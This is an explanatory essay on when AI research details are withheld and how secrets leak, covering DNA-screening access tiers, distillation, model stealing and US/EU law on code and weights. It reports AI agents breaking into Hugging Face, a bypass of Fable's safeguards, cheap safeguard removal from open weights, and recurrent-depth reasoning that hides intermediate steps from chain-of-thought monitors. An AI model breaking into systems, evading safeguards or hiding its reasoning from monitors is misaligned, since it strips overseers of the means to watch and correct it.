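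Leaving a detail out of an AI paper tends to delay skilled readers rather than stop them. Settings missing from DeepSeek's first account of R1 delayed one expert team by about two months. Agents could often infer a single missing function from the surrounding code. If the gap is visible, readers also know where to look. Meanwhile, an honest researcher who fails to reproduce a redacted paper can't tell whether the result is wrong or the missing detail was essential.

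Publishing pseudo-code instead of code stops few experts from reproducing a system, and it makes review harder. *Nature* accepted pseudo-code in place of code for AlphaFold 3, and outside programmers later had to work out which lines were faulty. A reviewer with the program could have checked the pseudo-code against it.

### Hosted access

Outsiders with only hosted access can measure what a model does, but they can't examine its internals or keep an unchanged copy for later comparison. They also depend on the provider's permission. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), names legal liability as one of the main risks of outside evaluation, because a developer could accuse researchers of violating copyright or a contract.

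Keeping the weights on the server protects the model, but the provider has to show users the outputs, which contain information about the model that rivals can use to train their own.

### Managed access and the DNA-screening paper

The bird-flu dispute showed that when research is published only in part, someone has to decide who gets the withheld details. Scientists working on DNA synthesis set up a system for doing this in 2025.

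DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order and use software to check whether each sequence a customer requests resembles known dangerous ones. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes synthesis as a choke point because it is where a digital design becomes a physical instruction for making a protein.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether screening software would still recognise proteins of concern after AI design tools had altered their sequences. The team, which included Microsoft researchers, worked with four commercial synthesis companies, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, co-author Eric Horvitz's web page. Thousands of altered sequences passed undetected. The team and partners from several sectors then updated the software, and companies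 put the new version into use. It still missed about 3% of the variants that the team judged most likely to work. The study took place entirely on computers, so it doesn't show how many of the altered proteins would have been harmful.

Other scientists needed the data and code to check the findings and improve the screening, but the same files could have helped someone looking for gaps in it. Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, described the solution in a blog post, *When AI Meets Biology* (2025). *Science* made the paper available to everyone, and the sensitive material went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that promotes safeguards in the life sciences.

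The team sorted this material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and approved applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms before receiving the files. Under the rules, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft contributed an endowment to pay for the service.

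This arrangement protects the assembled data and software better than the idea behind them. The design tools were open-source, so a skilled group could try something similar after reading the paper, though it would lack the team's tested results. IBBIS can refuse an applicant, but it can't recall a file that an approved user has copied. The committee may find it easier to approve a well-known university than a small, unfamiliar laboratory, whatever their merits.

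The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The people who most needed the details were a small group of companies and software developers, and they could install a fix before the paper came out. There is no such fix for a general method of training better language models, and no small group of defenders to give it to. Even in DNA screening, the protection will need to be updated. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting dangerous synthetic proteins that nobody has made yet would be a significant future challenge.

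### Publication norms and MIRI's silence

Most AI researchers have no equivalent of IBBIS and decide for themselves what to withhold. In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to improve these decisions with six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It asked researchers to discuss possible harms in their papers, research leaders to review risks early and commend staff who point them out, and conferences to consider possible harms during peer review. None of the recommendations specified what a paper should leave out.

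Conferences have been more willing to ask authors to consider harms than to ask them to withhold detail. In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring a statement on the broader impact of each paper. The next year it moved the subject into a checklist, with questions about whether authors have discussed potential harms. Such questions may make an author notice a danger, but an author can answer all of them and still publish everything. The Partnership on AI turned towards the release of models, and its 2023 guidance for developers recommends precautions that depend on a model's capability and how it is released.

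In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results inside the institute unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit for safety. MIRI feared that a better understanding of AI might help others build dangerous systems. It also hoped researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to consider the effects of publishing each idea. Nate Soares, the director who announced the policy, acknowledged that it would make new researchers harder to attract and assess.

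Two years later MIRI reported that the research covered by the policy had largely failed, and it began to look for other approaches. In 2024 it made policy work and public communication its priorities. No important leak seems to have occurred, but that is weak evidence for the policy, because nobody outside MIRI can judge how much it had to hide. Outsiders also cannot tell whether criticism from other researchers would have revealed the problems sooner.

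### Rediscovery

A secret method can get out because a rival finds it independently or because someone who knows it passes it on. A simple formula shows how the two interact:

P(still secret after *t* years) = e^(−(*nλ* + *mμ*)*t*)

In the formula, *n* is the number of rivals looking for the method, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which each one finds it. The number of people who already know it is *m*, and *μ* is the yearly rate at which each of them takes or gives it to a rival. A rate of 0.2 means one event every five years on average. The formula assumes that these events are independent.

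The table shows how long it takes for the chance that the method is still secret to fall to one half, if each rival finds it at a rate of 0.2 a year and each insider passes it on at a rate of 0.01 a year. All the numbers are invented.

| Rivals | 50 people know the method | 10 people know the method |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12 months | 28 months |
| Five | 5.5 months | 7.6 months |
| Five, working twice as fast with AI | 3.3 months | 4.0 months |

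Telling fewer people about a method more than doubles the time it stays secret if there is one rival, but adds only about two months if there are five, because one of them will probably find the method anyway. Strict security therefore protects an unusual idea, which few rivals are pursuing, much better than an obvious next step. These estimates assume for convenience that rivals make discoveries independently. Real discoveries tend to come in clusters, since rivals read the same papers and hear the same rumours.

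Leading AI companies seem to fit the table's lower rows. In the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a research organisation, said that the core methods for transformers and the first stage of training had been public a few years earlier. Companies now rely more on later stages of training and new architectures, and they don't even reveal the size of their models. Yet Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic kept overtaking one another throughout 2025.

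That pattern would appear if each company could find its own equivalent of the others' secrets, but also if methods leaked quickly or if spending on chips mattered more than any secret.

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. About four months later, DeepSeek published R1 and its training method. That method may not be exactly the same as OpenAI's, but anyone who wanted a strong reasoning model no longer needed to know how OpenAI had trained o1.

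### Staff who leave, and theft

Employees who change jobs can take a lot of tacit know-how with them without taking any files. According to Mondaq's *AI And Trade Secret Protection*, a company that hires a rival's senior engineer learns which approaches the rival abandoned and why, and that knowledge can be worth more than anything in the rival's files. The new employer can then skip those experiments. Published papers seldom describe failures in such detail.

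AI may help people reconstruct withheld details from memory. Mondaq warns that a former employee can describe an architecture, its data and its weaknesses to a model, which can then produce a working approximation. National Law Review's *AI May Be the Missing Link to Your Company’s Trade Secret Theft* reports several recent concerns about executives who appeared to have taken secrets, and raises the suspicion that AI may have helped a competitor fill in missing parts. These warnings come from practice, and nobody has measured how often such reconstruction happens or how well it works for advanced AI.

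Withheld detail can be stolen. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential documents to a personal account in 2022. According to the US Department of Justice, he took more than 1,000 files on the chips in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Papers rarely contain this sort of engineering detail. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. But a competitor would need the chips as well as the files, and the conviction doesn't show how much it could have built from the files.

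Security measures protect model weights better than they protect methods. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways of attacking a developer's weights, and recommends keeping copies on a few closely monitored systems and limiting who has access. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes, so an unusual transfer has a fair chance of being noticed, and most employees never need their own copy. But an improvement to the training method may fit on one page. The people working on it have to understand it, and they discuss it in meetings, messages and documents.

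In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner complains that AI companies protect their most important secrets no better than ordinary business software. He wanted the United States to guard them like the designs of its bombers and submarines. That comparison depends on his forecast of how powerful AI will become, but his complaint about weak protection still has some merit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, reports that security testers used flaws in third-party software to get into Anthropic's Slack, the message service on which he says the company does much of its work.

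### What a model's outputs reveal

A company can keep every employee and file secure and still reveal something through its hosted model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, apart from an ambiguity that doesn't affect the outputs. A language model calculates a score for every token that might come next:

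scores = W × h

The vector h, the model's internal summary of the text so far, may have a few thousand numbers, while there are tens of thousands of scores. The scores can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as h has numbers, and an outsider with enough answers can work out the size of h. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them. The rest of the network and the training method stayed secret.

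Distillation is more useful to copiers. They train a model on another model's answers, as the Open R1 project did, and it acquires some of the other model's ability without their learning how the developer trained it. Mondaq's *Can You Keep (An AI) Secret?* treats this as a way to extract trade secrets. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, OpenAI's Astra had become the favourite target by November.

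Providers can make a model harder to copy by closing suspicious accounts and showing less of the model's reasoning. OpenAI has shown users only a summary of its models' reasoning since o1, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The full reasoning would be more useful than a summary for training a copy, but it would also help outside researchers understand why the model gave a particular answer, so withholding it hinders them too.

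### The four-month lag

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. Such estimates compare the dates when open and closed models reached similar capability. They don't measure how long a method stays secret.

Suppose a company discovers a training method in January and releases a model that uses it in September. An open model reaches the same scores the following January. The lag between the two models is four months, but the method has been secret for a year. It is still secret if the open model's developers reached those scores another way, such as by using a different method, distilling a closed model, combining published ideas or buying more chips. A method could also leak on the day of its discovery and have no effect on the lag, because the people who received it couldn't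 afford to use it.

The lag is more useful for judging hosted access. If it holds, a company that relies on its own servers to control a dangerous capability has roughly four months before people can download something similar. That figure is an average over general ability, and open models may lag by different amounts in programming and in knowledge of biology.

### Whether AI will make secrecy weaker

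Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist from February to July 2026, expects secrecy to offer less protection than it used to. He made the argument in a lecture published on 13 November, according to HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*, a Japanese news summary. According to the article, companies and states have kept an advantage by hiding their technology, but automated research could let a competitor develop the same technology without stealing it. The article adds that AI has already reached unpublished scientific findings on its own.

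In the formula, AI raises *λ*, the rate at which each rival finds the method. A rival's agents could try many variations of a published idea, including ones its staff would have found too tedious. This would help most when experiments are cheap and a test gives a clear score, as with many improvements to the later stages of training. A method whose value is only measurable in a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars would be much harder to find this way.

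AI agents can also learn how a program works from the finished product. In *Import AI 453*, Clark (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch and the AI evaluation organisation METR that tests how well AI models can rebuild complex existing software on their own. He reports that they can reverse engineer programs with thousands of lines of code. Withholding the source code of a distributed program therefore probably protects it less than it did a few years ago.

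Achiam is probably right about the direction, but the speed is uncertain. Agents still fail to rebuild most systems from papers, and they would have to rebuild a secret method without one. AI could also help a company keep secrets, because if agents do more of the research, fewer employees need to know the results, which lowers *m*. But the company would then have to protect the agents' records, which might contain everything a thief would want.

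### The case against withholding

Secrecy also makes it harder to check a developer's claims. The scientists who protested about AlphaFold 3 raised this objection, which is more serious when a company claims that a system is safe or warns that it is dangerous. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI agreed with OpenAI's warnings about advanced AI in September 2026 but criticised the company's lack of transparency. He said the warnings could look like self-interested hype unless OpenAI gave its concrete reasons, according to Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*.

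Critics also worry that if only a few companies know how to build the most capable systems, everyone else will have to accept their products and their judgement. According to Forbes BiH's *Bivši futurista OpenAI-ja upozorava na AI sisteme*, Achiam urged OpenAI to become more democratic when he left, and said that everyone should eventually have some say in work that will affect all of humanity. Publishing methods would only partly help, since few groups can afford to train a leading model. More people could use published methods for improving a downloaded model, but this would also create more opportunities for misuse.

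Both concerns arose in the dispute over "recurrent depth" in OpenAI's Astra model. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used the technique without announcing it.

An ordinary transformer sends its internal numbers through a fixed series of layers, perhaps 100 in a leading model, and then produces a token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that a model with a harder problem writes its intermediate results down as text, known as a chain of thought, and reads them back in. People can read that text too. With recurrent depth, the model sends the numbers through some of the layers again before it writes anything:

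s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)), for i = 1, 2, …, r

The model runs the same group of layers, R, r times. Each loop uses the same input e and changes the internal state s. The model produces a token only from the final state, so any reasoning in the earlier loops never appears as text.

Researchers have studied this idea in public for years. *Universal Transformers*, a 2018 paper mainly by Google researchers, described a looped design. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping and colleagues trained a recurrent-depth model with 3.5 billion parameters and released its weights and code. Rivals therefore didn't need OpenAI to explain the technique, but they did learn from the report that a leading developer had found it worth using in a flagship model. When GPT-3 came out, that kind of news had mattered more than code.

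Safety researchers wanted to know how much of Astra's reasoning had become unreadable. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that outside investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to reconstruct the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, said the company cared deeply about monitoring and would share more details of the architecture later.

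OpenAI may be right about Astra. Several experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about this model than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. But outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's assurance without knowing how many loops the model used, in which layers, and how well the written reasoning matched what the model did. OpenAI could have given those details to independent evaluators under a confidentiality agreement, much as IBBIS does with the screening data, without publishing enough for others to copy the technique.

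## How the law treats code, descriptions and weights

In the United States and the European Union, the law leaves most decisions about publishing AI research to the author. Some rules limit what people may release or send abroad, but few of them distinguish a description from a working program, and those few cover narrow areas such as encryption and copy protection. American export rules depend mainly on whether the material is already public. The EU's AI Act and the newer American state laws depend on the size of a model and on whether its developer offers it to others.

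### Published material and the export rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover American goods, software and "technology" that have both civilian and military uses. Technology here means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so a methods description can qualify. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, even within the United States. However, many covered items can go to most countries without a licence.

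Published material is outside the regulations. The federal rule *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR) defines unclassified technology or software as published once the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Release through libraries, open conferences or public websites counts. So does sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance. The exclusion covers most open-source software, according to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software*.

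The exclusion depends on who can get the material and hardly at all on its content. An engineer who emails a secret training method to a colleague in China may need a licence. If her company posts the same text on a public website, the regulations no longer apply to it. Foreign governments can read a public website too, so restricting further copies would hinder researchers without keeping the text from those governments.

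Universities also rely on a second exclusion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) exempts technology or software from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. A professor can therefore discuss an unfinished method with foreign students. A company that always meant to keep its method secret can't use this exclusion, and a university group that decides halfway through to withhold part of its work presumably loses it for that part.

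These rules favour full publication over managed access. The pseudo-code for AlphaFold 3 appeared in *Nature*, so it counts as published. The weights don't, because researchers have to apply for them and are not allowed to pass them on. Nor do the DNA-screening files that approved applicants receive under a confidentiality agreement. Few such transfers would need a licence, but developers who share sensitive material carefully have to check whether they need one, while those who post everything online generally don't.

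The exclusion for published material has two exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under the regulations unless it meets further conditions. A file posted online also stays controlled if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use it directly to make a gun or its frame, but this does not cover an article explaining how the part works. The firearms exception is the closest the export rules come to separating a description from a working program, and AI has no similar exception.

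### The 2025 control on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an export control on the weights of some advanced AI models. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied the control to "closed-weight" models, whose weights the developer had not published. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10^26 operations of training compute, which few if any models had reached at the time. BIS listed the weights as technology, the category for information, rather than as software.

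The control restricted the transfer of finished closed-weight models. It didn't apply to open-weight models, or to papers or pseudo-code about closed ones. BIS also warned cloud companies to be careful when training an advanced model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and then handing over the weights.

The rule took effect at once but gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration told its enforcement officers to ignore the rule until BIS formally repealed it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. On 19 November 2026, a new rule removed most of the old one, including the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control on weights had been law for 22 months and was never enforced.

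The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents this as closing a gap, since a company that couldn't import the chips could still rent them abroad. A limit on chips may matter more than any limit on the paper for someone trying to rebuild a large model from a published method, but it does nothing about methods that need only a few chips. The rule is provisional, and BIS is taking comments until January 2027.

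### The letter to Anthropic

Even without a general control on weights, the US government can restrict a particular model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

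The order came in an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may otherwise allow. Just Security, a legal website, notes that the department had often used such letters for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. This time the concern was hacking. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had told the government of a way round Fable's safeguards, which were meant to keep the public from using Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

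The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows a licence requirement when an item might reach a foreign military-intelligence user. Treating access to a hosted model as an export was new. A foreign user of Fable received text, while the weights stayed on the company's servers. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) asks whether the export is the weights, the calculation that produces an answer, or the capability itself.

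An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on the exclusion for published software, because many people were already using the models. That argument looks weak. The public could use Fable but not download it or pass it on, so the software itself was not public in the sense of the rule. The argument would have been much stronger if Anthropic had posted the weights. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. No court settled the matter, because the department withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for releasing future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

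The order worked because Anthropic hosted the models and could turn them off. With downloadable weights, the same order could at most have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on such models help only at the right chokepoints. People who already had copies could also have removed the safeguards. Doing this to one of Meta's open models cost less than $200 in research that NTIA's *Public Safety* cites.

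### Source code as speech

An earlier dispute over export rules produced the best-known American opinion on whether source code is speech. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. He had described it in a paper, using English and equations, and written it as two short programs in C. The State Department, which then classed encryption software as a munition, told him he needed a licence. After he sued in 1995, the government conceded that he could publish the paper but maintained that he needed a licence for the programs.

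In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, even though a computer can also run it, because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas precisely to one another. It held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The system was invalid because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and gave applicants no firm deadline for a decision and no adequate review by a court. The majority limited its opinion to encryption source code and took no position on object code, the machine-readable form that few people can follow.

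People still cite *Bernstein* in arguments about AI. CounterPunch's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026), an opinion piece about the letter to Anthropic, argues that code is speech and AI models are code, so the government has no right to control them. The first step rests on an opinion that is no longer binding, because the appeals court withdrew it later in 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case before more judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the case ended without another ruling on appeal. A sounder precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but that the government may still regulate what the code does.

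Such regulation can cover both posting a program and linking to it, as *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program called DeCSS that removed the encryption from DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans distributing tools for getting round copy protection. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered him to take the program down and stop knowingly linking to copies elsewhere. The appeals court in New York upheld the order.

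The appeals judges accepted that computer code, including object code, is speech. But because code also makes a machine do something, and the law was aimed at that function, they applied a more lenient test than they would to a law aimed at ideas. Under that test, a restriction is valid if it serves a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing expression and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. Preventing the unlawful copying of films met the test. Preventing a serious cyberattack or biological attack presumably would too, though a court would still ask whether the restriction went further than necessary.

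### Touretzky's gallery

David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified for Corley at the trial in 2000. He also built an online gallery of versions of the DVD decryption program. One was ordinary source code. Another was in a programming language that had no compiler, so no computer could run it and it was in effect pseudo-code. The gallery also had explanations in mathematical notation and plain English, and contributors later sent in a poem, a song and pictures of the code.

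All of these versions conveyed the same method. Touretzky asked which of the versions in between would be lawful if a judge could ban the source code but not the English explanation. A programmer could turn the English into pseudo-code and the pseudo-code into a program, and both steps were fairly mechanical. Touretzky concluded that the distinction was irrational.

Kaplan found the demonstration convincing up to a point, and agreed that code and prose can carry the same ideas. But he noted in a footnote that if the versions are equivalent, an order against the code alone is either too broad or too narrow, as Touretzky had admitted on the witness stand. The studios had asked only for an order against the program, so Kaplan didn't have to decide whether he could also ban the descriptions.

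The appeals court's reasoning roughly separates programs from instructions such as recipes and blueprints. Instructions produce nothing until a person has understood them, decided to act on them and done the work, while a program can produce its result almost at once for someone who understands none of it. On this view pseudo-code belongs with the recipe, since a reader has to understand it well enough to write the program. The line may be blurred, but courts often have to draw lines through a continuum, and for most users there is a real difference between a working tool and an explanation.

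AI agents weaken that answer. If an agent can turn a user's pseudo-code into a working program, the conversion takes little human understanding. Agents don't yet do this reliably for whole AI systems, but they could easily do it for something as small as the DVD program. A court that accepted Touretzky's premise today could protect the program as fully as the prose, but nothing in his argument would stop it from letting lawmakers restrict dangerous prose as well.

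The gallery is also a less exact model for large AI systems than for DVD decryption. The decryption method was short, and each complete version contained everything a competent programmer needed. Pseudo-code for a language model leaves out the weights, and translating it into working code, however carefully, will not recover them. For these systems, there is a fairly sharp line between the program and the trained model, but not between the description and the program.

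Whether weights are speech is unsettled. Nobody reads billions of weights to learn what other researchers think, as programmers do with source code, but researchers study released weights and build on them, and people use them to produce text. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as unclear but argues that any licensing system for weights should still include First Amendment protections. Judging by the *Bernstein* opinion, these might include clear standards, deadlines and access to a court, and a private letter with no public reasons offers few of them.

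American law gives descriptions strong but not absolute protection. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had drawn on public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. American law also makes it a crime to distribute instructions for weapons of mass destruction while intending someone to use them in a violent crime. This law would therefore rarely apply to a researcher who published a method in good faith.

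### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Since August 2025, a provider that places a new one on the European market has had four main duties:

- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training and testing, and give it to the authorities on request
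- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

The Act waives the first two duties for a model released under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information about its architecture and usage. A research-only licence doesn't qualify. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory, because a provider can publish weights without revealing anything about the training data.

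The waiver ends if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities are among the most advanced and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The provider then has to produce all the documentation, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The reasoning is that a free licence doesn't make a highly capable model less dangerous. Published weights also don't show the authorities what the provider found in its tests.

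The compute threshold leaves out some strong open models. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the threshold, so R1's capability would not by itself have triggered the presumption. Outside estimates put GPT-4, an older and in many respects weaker model, at twice the threshold.

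A provider of an open-weight model can't carry out all of its duties after release. Özcan and colleagues note that the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act describes the difficulty of monitoring such models and emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to later users. Under the code, a provider's commitment to protect the weights ends when it publishes or deletes them. The Act therefore doesn't ban open release at any level of capability, but a provider that follows the code must first judge the risk acceptable.

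The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models do not seem to apply to a pure research publication, because a paper, pseudo-code or training code without weights is not a model. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, along with research and testing before a model goes on the market. It is less clear whether the duties apply when a university posts the weights of a capable research model and companies begin to use it. Separate EU rules on dual-use exports, like the American ones, exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research.

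### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. By the time they release such a model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report and publish a safety framework, which includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering.

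The law requires a developer to guard its "unreleased" weights but doesn't stop it from posting them. Posting them counts as a release, so the reporting duties apply. The definition of catastrophic risk also takes marginal risk into account, as it excludes information from a model if that information is available in much the same form elsewhere.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Neither law requires a developer to publish its training method or source code.

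California lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than silent omission, because readers can tell that something is missing and an investigator may later be able to see it. But an outsider may find it hard to tell whether a company has cited public safety to protect its trade secrets.

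No law in either state requires a methods paper to include the details, so an author needs no legal excuse to leave them out. Trade-secret law gives companies a further reason to omit them, because it protects information only while it stays secret. In a Californian counterpart to the DVD case, the organisation that licensed the encryption sued Andrew Bunner, who had also posted DeCSS, for revealing a trade secret. In 2003 the state's highest court held that free speech did not prevent an order against him if the secret was genuine. The following year a lower court overturned the order because the program had already spread so widely that there was probably no secret left to protect.

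### What each regime leaves to the author

| Regime | Description or pseudo-code | Source code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | Outside the rules once public, or when submitted for publication | The same, apart from some encryption software and machine-ready firearm files | Outside the rules once public; the government may demand a licence for unpublished ones |
| US free-speech law | Strong protection, with rare exceptions | Protected as speech, but lawmakers may restrict what it does | Unsettled |
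| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No duty | No duty for code alone | Duties on the provider, fewer for open models unless they pose systemic risk |
| California and New York frontier laws | No duty | No duty | Reports on release above 10^26 FLOP; large developers have to protect unreleased weights |

Researchers doing ordinary AI work can therefore publish results, methods descriptions and pseudo-code with little legal risk, and usually source code too. They can generally also withhold any of these, unless a funder, employer or journal requires publication. The voluntary publication norms and developers' own thresholds guide these choices, with little legal backing.

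The compute thresholds also leave out small specialised models, some of which are more dangerous than their size suggests. Neither the European rules for general-purpose models nor the two state laws would have covered the release of the drug-discovery program that researchers reversed to propose toxic molecules. Other laws forbid making the chemicals, but the researchers could have decided for themselves whether to publish the program.
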